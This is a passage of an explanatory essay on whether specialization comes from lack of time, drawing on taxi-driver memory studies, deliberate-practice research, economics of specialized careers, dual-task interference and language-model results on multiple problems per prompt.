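The evidence about memory is weaker than popular accounts suggest. At the end of the study, the qualified drivers recalled a complicated drawing significantly worse than the controls did. In *Navigating a Taxi Driver's Brain*, a Naked Scientists interview about the study, Maguire said the qualified drivers did worse on some spatial memory tests at the end than at the start. Woollett's thesis gives the scores from both the start and the end.

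| Group | Drawing recalled at the start (out of 36) | Drawing recalled at the end (out of 36) | Objects placed correctly at the end (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (39) | 22.4 | 21.9 | 12.8 |
| Failed or gave up (20) | 23.4 | 22.6 | 13.8 |
| Controls (31) | 25.0 | 25.8 | 13.7 |

The researchers used a different drawing each time to stop people benefiting from practice, so small changes in the raw scores mean little. The gap between the qualified drivers and the controls is more informative, and it grew from 2.6 points before training to 3.8 points. Woollett tested directly whether the groups had changed differently over time and found no significant effect, and no significant fall among those who qualified. The 2011 paper's inference of a change is unreliable because it relies on the gap being significant at the end but not at the start, and a small widening can be enough to make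 a gap significant. The failed trainees, whose brains had not measurably changed, ended 3.2 points behind the controls.

The object test fits the idea of a tradeoff better. The failed trainees did as well as the controls, and only the qualified drivers did worse, by about one object in 16. But Woollett had not designed this test when the study began, so nobody knows how the same men would have scored before training. The study therefore shows that individual drivers' hippocampi grew, but not that their memory got worse.

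### Doctors and retired drivers

Woollett also tested whether other people who memorize a great deal have a similar difficulty. The thesis compared 23 doctors and medical students with 23 people who had similar reasoning scores but had not gone to university. It left out surgeons and radiologists, whose work may rely more on spatial skill. Woollett found no detectable difference between the groups' brains, even under a lenient statistical threshold, or between their scores on the memory tests. On the complicated drawing, the medical group scored 24.5 and the others 23.0. Woollett did not give them the object test, but the results suggest that spending years learning facts is not enough to cause the drivers' difficulty.

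If using the Knowledge causes the drivers' poorer recall, giving up the job might reverse it. Retired drivers were hard to find because many healthy ones keep working into their seventies. After more than two years of recruiting, Woollett had 10 retired drivers, 10 working drivers of similar age and 10 retired controls. In recalling the drawing, the working drivers scored 15.4 points, the retired drivers 17.5 and the controls 21.8. This order fits a recovery after retirement, but only the gap between working drivers and controls was statistically significant. The retired drivers also had less grey matter at the back of the hippocampus than the working drivers, and took less direct routes through a video-game version of London. The controls had higher verbal IQs, and nobody had tested the retired drivers before they retired. Woollett calls the findings preliminary.

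### Space, interference or selection

One explanation is that learning London may use up space in the hippocampus that would otherwise store new locations. The hippocampus as a whole did not grow in the men who qualified, and the front part is smaller in experienced drivers, which seems to be a tradeoff for the larger back part. Woollett and Maguire also suggest that so much learning may bring the connections between nerve cells close to their maximum strength.

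If so, drivers with less grey matter at the front should do worse on the tests, as should those who had driven longer. Woollett and Maguire found neither pattern in 2009, though with only 20 drivers they could have missed a modest one. The qualified trainees' weaker scores also appeared before any measurable shrinkage. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* (2020) treats the drivers' brain pattern as reliable but describes the link between hippocampal size and navigation in the general public as unclear. Griesbauer and colleagues report that several studies found such a link, but two newer studies with larger samples did not.

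A shortage of space should also make it hard for drivers to learn a new city. Woollett and Maguire tested this in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010), with the same 20 drivers who had struggled with the object test in the thesis. The drivers watched film of two overlapping routes through Blackrock, a town near Dublin, four times and then drew maps. Their maps included 9.1 of the 16 stretches of road, while the controls' maps included 5.4. The drivers were also better at putting landmarks in order along a route. Their experience had evidently taught them something useful about learning towns in general.

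The same drivers then watched a sequence of photographs of a real part of London into which the researchers had inserted streets from Bath, and were told that the area had been partly rebuilt. They recognized the new scenes about as well as those from Blackrock, but on their maps they drew only 3.8 of the 11 new stretches of road. One driver said, "I couldn't link the old with the new." Woollett and Maguire interpret this as interference from memories of London that resemble the new material. Controls did not know London well enough to take this test, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary residents would have found the altered district easier.

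Interference fits this result better than limited storage does, and practice seems to overcome it. Drivers told the researchers that they struggled when the Canary Wharf district opened but eventually learned it. Interference explains the object test less well, because positions on a board have little in common with a map of London. Woollett and Maguire say that the relationship between the two sets of findings is unclear. In her thesis, Woollett proposes that limited storage makes objects' positions harder to learn and that interference makes altered parts of London harder to learn, but she calls this speculative.

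For the drawing test, the evidence comes closest to supporting selection. The men who trained scored slightly below the controls before training, and those who failed to qualify ended up about as far behind as those who qualified. Perhaps the job attracts men who are a little weaker at this kind of recall. Selection is less convincing for the object test, where the failed trainees showed no deficit, but the men who qualified could already have differed from the others in ways the first tests did not measure. Woollett and Maguire raise the possibility that some people are genetically more disposed to hippocampal growth.

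Independent replication would help to settle this. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* (2020), a review of how jobs affect the brain, restates the hippocampal findings. Griesbauer and colleagues accept that learning the Knowledge seems to have a downside, but the only studies they cite for it come from Maguire's own group.

### Why practice time is an unlikely cause

Whatever its cause, the deficit is narrow. Drivers learn faces, stories and whole towns at least as well as other people do, and there is no sign that their work suffers. They consistently do worse on two laboratory tests, remembering a drawing and remembering where a few objects go.

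A shortage of practice time would not obviously produce this pattern. Nobody practises putting 16 photographs back on a board, and the drivers and controls had the same time to study it. Drivers who had spent too many hours on London should be worse at things that take years to learn, such as a foreign language, but not at a task that is new to everyone. The years of training might have displaced some activity that keeps this kind of memory sharp, but no study has tested that. If later work confirms that the training itself causes the loss, a longer life would not remove it, because the limit would lie in how a single brain stores and separates locations. The taxi drivers are therefore the best human candidate for a specialization tradeoff that does not come from a lack of time to learn.

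## Expert careers: how much of specialization is lack of time

Learning their skill may have made the taxi drivers' memory slightly worse, but for most experts the main tradeoff is time. Someone who spends ten years training as a surgeon can't spend those years training as a concert violinist, and few people live long enough to do both in turn. If lack of time were the whole explanation for specialization, people who lived several times as long would specialize much less, and a machine with far more time would face a much milder tradeoff.

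### How many hours mastery takes

The best-known figure for the practice needed to become an expert is 10,000 hours. According to Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best*, Malcolm Gladwell popularized it in *Outliers* (2008), drawing on a 1993 study of violin students in which the top performers had practised for an average of 10,000 hours by the age of 20. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who led the study, focused on what he called deliberate practice, meaning activities that are designed to improve performance, take effort, are usually not enjoyable, and can be kept up for only a few hours a day. He attributed differences in performance mainly to the amount of this practice, and thought inherited factors mattered only through motivation and general energy.

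Chess is a good place to check this, because players have a numerical rating based on their results. Masters score at least 2,200 points on this scale, called Elo, and grandmasters usually score above 2,500. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, how many hours a week they had studied and played in each year of their lives. The researchers used old rating lists to work out when 34 of the players had become masters. These players had needed 11,053 hours on average, close to the famous figure of 10,000. But the fastest needed only 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, and some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. For solitary study alone, the range was even wider, from 728 hours to 16,120. Players were recalling hours from years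 earlier, so some of the spread is error, but errors would have to be very large to produce the eightfold gap in total hours between the fastest and slowest masters.

At four hours a day, 11,053 hours take about seven and a half years, so a 50-year career has room for six skills as demanding as master-level chess. The slowest master would have had time for three. These estimates assume that skills don't fade and that a person can start learning one at any age. Even so, most people seem to have time to master more skills than they do.

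Further hours also bring smaller gains. In Gobet and Campitelli's statistical fit, each tenfold increase in the hours spent playing and studying with others was associated with 243 more rating points. Going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 adds 243 points, and another 10,000 hours add only 73. A player who had spent 2,000 of their 10,000 hours on something else would be about 24 points weaker, a small loss in exchange for competence in a second field. The fit compares different players, not one player over time, so it is only a rough guide to what an individual would gain or lose.

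Extra years of practice might also help less if they come late in life. Gobet and Campitelli found that 24 per cent of players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with about 2 per cent of those who started later. Later starters had lower ratings even after allowing for total practice. The relative difference was much smaller at the less demanding standard of 2,000 rating points, which 76 per cent of early starters and 55 per cent of late starters reached. An earlier study of chess players had found that starting age added no predictive power beyond practice hours. Burgoyne (2019) did find a modest advantage for an earlier serious start after allowing for experience, with each standard deviation of delay associated with a peak rating 0.15 standard deviations lower.

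Starting ages were not randomly assigned, so children who take chess seriously at eight may also be keener or more gifted than those who wait until 15. If young brains do learn chess better, a longer life would remove less of the tradeoff than we would estimate from practice hours, because the extra years would all be adult years.

### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald looked beyond chess in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), a meta-analysis of 157 results from more than 11,000 people. Deliberate practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. Variance measures how much people differ. Explaining 26 per cent of it means a correlation of about 0.5, so a player who had practised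 one standard deviation more than average would tend to be about half a standard deviation better. In education, the advantage would be a fifth of a standard deviation.

These percentages describe differences between people, not how much each person gains by practising. If every violinist in a sample had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences among them, although none of them could play without it. Members of a profession have often had similar amounts of training, which may be part of the reason practice explains so little of the differences in their performance. The percentages do imply that giving everyone the same number of hours would leave most of the differences in place.

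Ericsson rejected this kind of conclusion, and the dispute was sharpest over a second meta-analysis. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) again found that practice left much of the variance in performance unexplained. Ericsson called its methods flawed. The main objection from his side of the debate is that such analyses lump deliberate practice together with less effective training, which would make practice look weaker than it is. Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) replied that Ericsson's work was influential but his criticism was contradictory. They had also considered whether poor measurement of practice could explain their result, and found that deliberate practice explained well under half of the variance across a wide range of assumptions about measurement error. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*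 (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) later questioned whether Ericsson's view was viable as a testable theory.

Newer data partly support Ericsson. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* used activity records from 44,213 Chess.com players. They spent more than 90 per cent of their time playing games, but activities resembling deliberate practice improved their ratings 3.61 times as much per unit of time. Counting all hours alike therefore hides differences in how much players gain from them. But these differences can't explain Gobet and Campitelli's whole range. If the fastest master had only done efficient practice and the slowest had only played games, the slowest would have needed 3.6 times as many hours, but the actual ratio was 7.8. Most of the online players were not training for master level, so the efficiency ratio may differ for those who are. Still, people probably differ in something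 besides the number and quality of their hours, and more time would not make up for it.

### Breadth before excellence

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse of the expected link between early specialization and top adult performance. If young people have a fixed budget of practice time, hours spent on a second sport or instrument are lost to the first, so the very best adults should be those who narrowed down earliest. The review, published in Science and coauthored by Macnamara and Hambrick, combines 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who performed at the top international level, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and opera composers. It mainly compares the very best adults with others just below them, for example athletes who won international medals or finished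 in the top ten with athletes who were among the best only in their own country.

Better junior athletes had started their main sport earlier, practised it more, and practised other sports less, as expected from the time budget. Among adults, all three relationships were reversed. World-class athletes had also practised two other sports for nine years, on average, during childhood and adolescence.

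| Difference between the very best and those just below them | Athletics | Science | Music | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More practice in other disciplines | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.39 | no data |
| Slower early progress | 0.43 | 0.41 | no data | 0.56 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69 per cent of the lower group. The evidence is uneven. For science, one dataset compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had studied or worked in more fields, were less likely to have won a scholarship as students and took longer to become full professors. Another dataset counts professions and hobbies outside science, including music and crafts. The music figure comes from 911 operas by 59 renowned composers. An opera tended to be more successful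 if its composer had written more works across all genres, but less successful if more of the composer's earlier operas were of the same type. The chess comparison includes only 15 players who ranked in the world's top three and 9 who ranked fourth to tenth. The top three were 48 rating points stronger at their peak, but had been 62 points weaker at age 14.

Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them, varied learning may make them better learners, or they may avoid burnout, injury and getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy. If the benefit comes from finding a good match, someone who already knew the right discipline would gain nothing from trying others. Burnout and injury have no obvious counterpart in training a model. Only better learning would be positive transfer, and the data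 do not show which explanation is right.

Early and later stars are also mostly different people, according to the review. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82 per cent did not do so as seniors, and 72 per cent of senior internationals had not done so as juniors. These percentages imply that about 12 per cent of athletes who competed internationally at either level did so at both.

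This measure makes the overlap look small even when early success is a strong sign of later success. Güllich and colleagues report that international juniors were 49 times as likely as other young athletes, who outnumber them by more than 99 to 1, to reach international level as adults. They also report that the top 1 per cent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 per cent of earners are 99 per cent different people. But even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the two groups would still be 80 per cent different, because the group of earners is five times as large.

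Critics think the reversal among the best adults may also be an illusion. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted on the Danish blog Punditokraterne (*Selektions bias*, 2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 early stars and 100,000 other children.

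| Group | Children | Reach national level only | Reach world level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stars | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Others | 100,000 | 200 | 20 |

An early star is 50 times as likely as another child to reach world level, but early stars make up 9 per cent of national-level adults and only 5 per cent of world-level ones. A researcher who compared the two adult groups would conclude that early success is associated with not reaching world level. The other children who reached national level did so without a head start, so they probably had some other advantage, such as unusual talent, which helped a larger share of them reach world level. Early specialization may likewise help everyone who does it and still be less common among the very best than among those just below them.

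*Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations and longitudinal data on chess players and athletes in which selection alone weakened or reversed the apparent benefit of early advantages. The size of the effect depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. Güllich and colleagues had anticipated a statistical objection, arguing that neither the narrow range of ability among top performers nor regression to the mean would produce a negative relationship. That is a fair answer to those two problems, but it doesn't address the critics' point that selecting people by their success can produce one.

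The review gives good evidence that early, single-minded practice is unnecessary for reaching the top, since most senior internationals were not junior internationals. Its evidence that breadth itself causes later excellence is weaker. If breadth does cause it, a pure time budget does not describe people correctly, because hours in one discipline would add to skill in another. At a minimum, practising two other sports for nine years did not stop these athletes from becoming the best in the world.

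### The burden of knowledge

In fields where knowledge accumulates, time may become scarcer with each generation. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that as technology advances, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new, a problem he calls the burden of knowledge. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower area. Both responses reduce what one inventor can do alone, so inventors rely more on teams, and economic growth may suffer.

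Suppose it takes 8 years to learn a field and an inventor has 48 years in total for study and work. That leaves 40 years for inventing. If the field doubles in size, learning all of it takes 16 years and leaves 32. The inventor could instead learn half of the field in 8 years and work with someone who has learned the other half.

In a large dataset of individual inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialization and teamwork all rose over time, as this argument predicts. Jones has also studied great inventors and Nobel laureates. According to *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), which analyzes that work, the average age at which they made their great contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. This supports the same account, but because the evidence is also Jones's, it is not an independent test of the 2009 findings.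 Other changes could also have contributed to these trends. Cheaper travel and communication make teams easier to run, and universities can lengthen training for reasons that have little to do with how much there is to know.

The Nobel laureates' wide interests do not contradict Jones. The laureates had more varied experience than other eminent scientists, while Jones compares inventors with earlier inventors. A whole profession can become narrower while its best members remain broader than their colleagues. If Jones is right, this part of human specialization comes from a shortage of time. Someone with a working life of 96 years instead of 48 could learn the doubled field and still have 80 years left for inventing.

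### Why narrow careers pay

People would have a reason to specialize even if they could learn everything equally well. In *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983), the economist Sherwin Rosen argues that learning a skill takes the same investment however much the learner later uses it, so the return is highest for someone who uses the skill constantly. A person who learns ten skills makes ten such investments and has less time to use each skill.

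Suppose that a working life has 80,000 hours and that each skill takes 2,000 hours to learn.

| Learner | Hours spent learning | Hours of skilled work | Learning hours per 100 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with one skill | 2,000 | 78,000 | 2.6 |
| Person with ten skills | 20,000 | 60,000 | 33 |
| Model with ten skills, a million copies used for 1,000 hours each | 20,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.002 |

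Ten specialists who trade with each other produce 780,000 hours of skilled work, and ten generalists produce 600,000. The specialists produce 30 per cent more, although nobody is more talented, forgets anything or suffers interference between skills. On these assumptions, if working lives were ten times as long, the figures would be 7.98 million and 7.8 million hours, and the advantage would shrink to about 2 per cent, removing nearly all of the incentive to specialize.

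In practice, some specialization would remain even if people had more time. *Specialized Careers* (2014), an economics article, mentions comparative advantage as another reason to specialize: people differ in what they do relatively well, and everyone gains if each concentrates on that. Competition also encourages specialization. The player who gave 2,000 of 10,000 hours to something else lost an estimated 24 rating points, which is trivial in a club but half the gap between the world's top three players and the next seven. Apart from events such as the decathlon, few contests reward the combination of skills that the player might have gained in those hours.

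When a human expert retires, the next one must learn the skill from the beginning, but a developer can copy a trained model's parameters, so one training run serves every use of every copy. For simplicity, the last row of the table counts training in the same units as human learning. Even if ten skills take ten times as much training as one, the amount of training per hour of use is negligible.

A developer can copy a specialist model just as easily as a general one, so copying does not make the general model better at anything. It removes the penalty a person faces for breadth, but a larger model still needs more computation for each answer.

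### A lifetime of reading

A person also has time to read only a tiny fraction of the text a large language model trains on. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words, or 3.5 billion tokens at three quarters of a word per token. Few people read that much. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* that many of the best-performing models with public parameters, including the Qwen, Llama 3 and Olmo families, train on 4 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, roughly 1,100 to 8,600 times the reader's lifetime total.

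People learn far more from each word than these models do, which is why the models are not thousands of times as skilled as a well-read person. Someone who read for two hours a day from age 6 to 18 would read about 130 million words, or 175 million tokens. Many people can reason, argue and learn a profession after that much reading, but a language model trained from scratch on the same amount of text would be very poor. The calculation leaves out what people learn from seeing, doing and talking.

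More training text also brings diminishing returns. In the formula for a model's loss, each doubling of the text lowers the loss by less than the previous one, and no amount of text reduces the part due to the model's size. The ratio of a model's tokens to a person's is evidence that the model has a much looser time budget, but it doesn't measure how much more the model knows.

A budget that large lets a developer include medicine, law, chess and twenty languages in one training run and still give each enough practice, which a person could not do with ten professions. Some models already have more text than they can use efficiently. Seto and colleagues point out that even models with fewer than 7 billion parameters train on trillions of tokens, far more than a standard rule recommends for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. By that rule, a developer would do better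 to use the same computation to train a larger model on less text. Small models like these are more likely to be limited by capacity than by the lack of time that limits human experts.

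## Doing two tasks at once, in people and in networks

Given enough years, one person could become both a surgeon and a concert violinist, but nobody could perform surgery and play a concerto at the same time. Generality requires only having many skills, not using them simultaneously. Limits on simultaneous use are still relevant because, according to one theory, they are a tradeoff for learning many things quickly. They differ from the gradient conflicts described earlier, which arise during learning rather than use.

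### The psychological refractory period

When people respond to two stimuli in quick succession, the second response is delayed more the closer together the stimuli are. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period, after the brief period when a nerve cell that has just fired is hard to fire again. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, traces the finding to 1931. Researchers have since found the delay when one stimulus is a sound and the other a picture. They have also found it when people answer with a hand and a foot, or a hand and the voice, so fingers getting in each other's way can't explain it.

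In *Dual-task Interference When a Response is Not Required*, Van Selst and Johnston tested 20 students at NASA's Ames Research Center. The students heard a tone and pressed one of two keys, depending on its pitch. They then saw an A or an H and pressed with the left or right foot. The letter appeared 43, 200, 514 or 1,142 milliseconds after the tone. The students took 461 milliseconds longer to respond to the letter at the shortest gap than at the longest.

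The leading explanation is a bottleneck in choosing responses. Each task involves perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and carrying it out, and people can choose only one response at a time. Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and carrying out 100, so either task alone takes 400. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the student has perceived it by 150, but is busy choosing the response to the tone until 300. Choosing and carrying out the response to the letter takes another 300, so that response comes at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared. If the letter appears a second after the tone, the response takes the normal 400.

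This model predicts that if a distorted letter takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response will be 50 milliseconds slower at a long gap but no slower at a short gap, because the student would have been waiting anyway. Similarly, a bank customer loses no time by filling in a form slowly while queueing. Van Selst and Johnston found that distorting the letter slowed responses at long gaps and had almost no effect at the shortest one. Harder tones delayed the response to the letter only when the gap was short. If both tasks drew on one pool of mental effort at every stage, distorting the letter should have slowed responses at least as much at short gaps as at long ones.

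### Whether practice removes the bottleneck

Practice can make the interference hard to detect. In *Skills of Divided Attention* (1976), Spelke, Hirst and Neisser had two students read short stories while writing down dictated words. After some weeks of practice, the students read with normal speed and comprehension, and could also sort the dictated words by meaning while reading. Spelke and her colleagues concluded that attention has no fixed capacity. But the study had only two participants, and Pashler points out that a task that seems continuous may need the bottleneck only occasionally. A practised student might switch between the story and the dictation too quickly for a measure such as reading speed to show it.

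Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, therefore timed individual responses. Participants heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". At the same moment as the tone, they saw a circle in one of three positions and pressed a key with the matching finger. The researchers told them to treat the tasks as equally important and paid them for speed. By the end of the fifth session, each person had done each task about 2,000 times.

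| Task | Session 2, together | Session 2, alone | Session 5, together | Session 5, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the tone | 725 ms | 604 ms | 456 ms | 445 ms |
| Press for the circle | 352 ms | 306 ms | 283 ms | 279 ms |

The delay from combining the tasks fell from 121 milliseconds to 11 for the tone and from 46 to 4 for the circle, and neither remaining delay was statistically significant. When the same people then had to prioritize the tone and answer it before the circle, a large delay returned. Schumacher and colleagues inferred that people often do tasks one at a time out of caution or because of instructions, and that no fixed bottleneck forces them to.

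Van Selst and Johnston found evidence against that. In half of their trials the tone required no response, so the students had no responses to coordinate, but they still responded to the letter 232 milliseconds more slowly at the shortest gap. But cautious students might have waited to find out whether the tone needed a response. The NASA students had also done only 128 practice trials before the test.

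Defenders of the bottleneck reply that practice shortens it without removing it. If choosing a response comes to take only 20 milliseconds, two tasks can delay each other by at most 20, so the 11 milliseconds left in the table, give or take 10, are as consistent with a short bottleneck as with none. The circle task was also so quick that people might have finished choosing a finger before they began choosing a word. To address this, Schumacher and colleagues made the two tasks about equally slow by scrambling which finger went with which position. After six sessions, 5 of 11 new participants could do both tasks together almost as fast as alone (451 milliseconds against 437), while 4 were still much slower together (693 against 528). Shin, Proctor and colleagues (2007) described the dispute as unresolved, and *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025) still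 presents a structural bottleneck and a strategic choice as rival accounts.

Either way, a few thousand trials can reduce the delay to almost nothing for some people and some pairs of tasks. But the improvement seems to be specific to the practised tasks (*Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer*). Someone with 10 skills has 45 pairs to practise, and with 100 skills the number rises to 4,950, so lack of time again limits people's ability to combine any two skills at will.

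### Shared and separate representations

Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, suggest why a system as large as the brain would be limited in doing two tasks at once. A network learns a new task faster if it can reuse internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for features such as pitch or colour. But tasks that use the same representations at the same time can interfere with each other, which researchers call crosstalk. Separate representations avoid crosstalk but take longer to learn.

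A network with two stimuli and two responses is enough to show this. The tone is +1 if high and −1 if low, and the letter is +1 for A and −1 for H. The voice answers "yes" to a positive signal and "no" to a negative one, and the hand presses right for positive and left for negative. The network has learned four tasks, one for each pairing of a stimulus (tone or letter) with a response (voice or hand). It holds one internal value for the tone and one for the letter, and each output is the sum of the values that are switched on.

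To answer only the letter by hand, the network switches on the letter's value and the hand. An H sends −1 to the hand, which correctly presses left. To answer the tone by voice at the same time, the network must also switch on the tone's value and the voice, so both outputs receive the sum of the two values. For a high tone and an A, each output gets 2, and both answers happen to be right. For a high tone and an H, each gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the network can't answer either task.

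A network can avoid the problem by using a separate internal value for each of the four tasks. It switches on the tone's value for the voice and the letter's value for the hand, and the two tasks don't mix. But separate values take more examples to learn. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn to recognize a stimulus and 100 to connect it to an output, the shared version needs 2 × 1,000 + 4 × 100 = 2,400 examples, and the separate version needs 4 × 1,000 + 4 × 100 = 4,400.

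Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, turned this into a general theory, which Nature Physics published in 2021. Two tasks conflict if they share a stimulus or a response, or if a third task links the stimulus of one to the response of the other. Under this rule, the four-task network can run only one task at a time, even though answering a tone by voice and a letter by hand have no stimulus or response in common. A network that had learned only those two tasks could run both at once. They tested the rule by training 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each. The size of the largest set of tasks without conflicts almost perfectly predicted how many tasks a network could run together at 90 per cent accuracy.

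They also asked whether the limit holds for larger networks. The largest conflict-free set of tasks grows in proportion to the network, but this helps only if the tasks can be chosen to avoid conflicts. For tasks chosen at random, the expected number that can run together grows far more slowly than the network does. Part of that result comes from how they measured it. They fixed the number of tasks chosen and divided the number that could run by the size of the network, so the ratio must eventually fall as the network grows.

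The conflict rule gives a clearer idea of when size helps. If every stimulus and every response is used in k tasks, each task conflicts with up to 2k(k − 1) others.

| Stimuli and responses | Tasks per stimulus | Total tasks | Chance that two random tasks conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of each | 3 | 30 | about 40% |
| 100 of each | 3 | 300 | about 4% |
| 100 of each | 30 | 3,000 | about 50% |

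Conflicts are less common in a larger network if it reuses each representation no more than the small one did. If reuse grows in proportion to the network's size, as it might in a network that learns quickly by sharing, conflicts stay as common as before. Petri and colleagues' rule treats interference as all or nothing, but in real networks it comes in degrees, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

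The theory fits the human evidence fairly well. If doing two tasks at once would garble both, it makes sense to do them in turn, and the bottleneck would then be a way of preventing crosstalk. Practice would help by building separate representations for the practised tasks. *Knowledge generalization and the costs of multitasking* (Garner and Dux, 2023) links the cost of multitasking to the ability to apply old knowledge to new tasks, and reviews the brain circuits involved in both. The University of Queensland's *What the Health* gives the example of walking and talking, which are easy to do together because choosing words has little to do with moving feet. It also says that being bad at multitasking means gaining transferable skills. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because a tradeoff in how brains are built does not imply that people who are worse at multitasking are better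 at learning.

According to this theory, generality makes people worse at doing two tasks at once, but not at doing either task alone. The theory therefore does not support the claim that a generalist must be worse than a specialist at each task.

### Several problems in one prompt

A language model writes one token after another, so it does not do two tasks at once as a person does when speaking and pressing a key. The nearest equivalent is to put several problems in one prompt, the text a user gives the model, and have it answer them all in one response. Early results showed only a small drop in performance. In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) had seven models, including GPT-4, classify up to 100 short texts in one prompt. The models averaged 72.3 per cent, against 75.5 per cent when each text had its own prompt.

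Putting several problems in one prompt reduced accuracy more when the problems were harder. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on sets of questions, with one question per prompt and then with several. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 3 to 9 problems per prompt, and on the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest, with 2 to 5. The three smaller models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

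| Parameters | MATH500, alone | MATH500, together | AIME, alone | AIME, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83% | 42% | 29% | 5% |
| 7 billion | 93% | 67% | 54% | 17% |
| 32 billion | 95% | 89% | 73% | 53% |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 97% | 92% | 82% | 52% |

On MATH500, the gap shrinks from 41 points in the smallest model to 5 in the largest, which looks like a capacity limit. The trend doesn't hold on AIME, where the largest model loses 29 points and the 32-billion-parameter one loses 20. Training also matters a great deal at a fixed size. Another model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason concisely, also scored 83 per cent alone but 73 per cent together, so most of the smallest model's loss did not come from a lack of parameters. Some models spent so much of their reasoning on the first question that they did badly on later ones.

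Accuracy on a batch can fall simply because a larger batch has more chances for error. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, ruled this out by scoring each problem separately and using only problems that a model had solved alone in all three attempts. Accuracy still fell on six of their eight datasets. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points when a prompt contained ten such problems.

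The cause seems to be that the model reasons less about each problem. In the open models, where the researchers could measure it, the reasoning spent on a problem shrank to roughly k^m of its normal length when k problems shared a prompt, with a median m of −0.54. With ten problems, each gets about 29 per cent of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy problems can still be solved with less reasoning, but problems that need long reasoning fail. The models had room to reason for longer, since most responses used less than a quarter of the text length the model could handle. Li and colleagues do not know why the reasoning shortens. In one model examined at three stages of post-training, reinforcement learning reduced the loss of accuracy but not the shortening.

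Very long lists cause a different difficulty. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on totals such as the number of positive reviews in a list. All the models had handled every item correctly on its own. They did slightly worse with 20 to 100 items, clearly worse above 200, and got fewer than a fifth of the totals right with 2,000. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Only an exact total counted as correct, which exaggerates the decline. A model that was right on 99.9 per cent of items would get all 2,000 right only about 14 per cent of the time. Size was again a poor guide to performance. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 use the same number of parameters for each token, but R1, which its developers trained to reason, averaged 68 per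 cent, while V3 averaged 39 per cent.

### Running many copies

A developer can avoid most of these losses by giving each problem to a separate copy of the model. The copies have the same parameters, but each is given only its own problem. They can work on problems in different fields at the same time, so a limit on what one copy can do at once does not limit the range of things the model can do.

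Giving each problem to a separate copy of a model takes more computation. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used about 6,000 tokens per science question when each had its own prompt and 2,000 when six shared one. Claude Opus 5 used about 22 per cent more tokens with separate copies. Li and colleagues saved some of this computation by grouping the problems the model could handle together and isolating the others, which cut the tokens by 43 per cent on average across seven datasets with no loss of accuracy. They also suggest that an AI agent working through a long job should pass steps that need a lot of reasoning to a copy that starts with a fresh context.

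Copying works best when a job splits into independent parts. Chen and colleagues' counting tasks split this way, since a separate copy can label each review and an ordinary program can add up the labels. Finding the two reviews out of 2,000 that contradict each other is harder to split, because there are 1,999,000 pairs to compare. A copy that sees only one review doesn't have enough information to identify which details will matter for the comparison.

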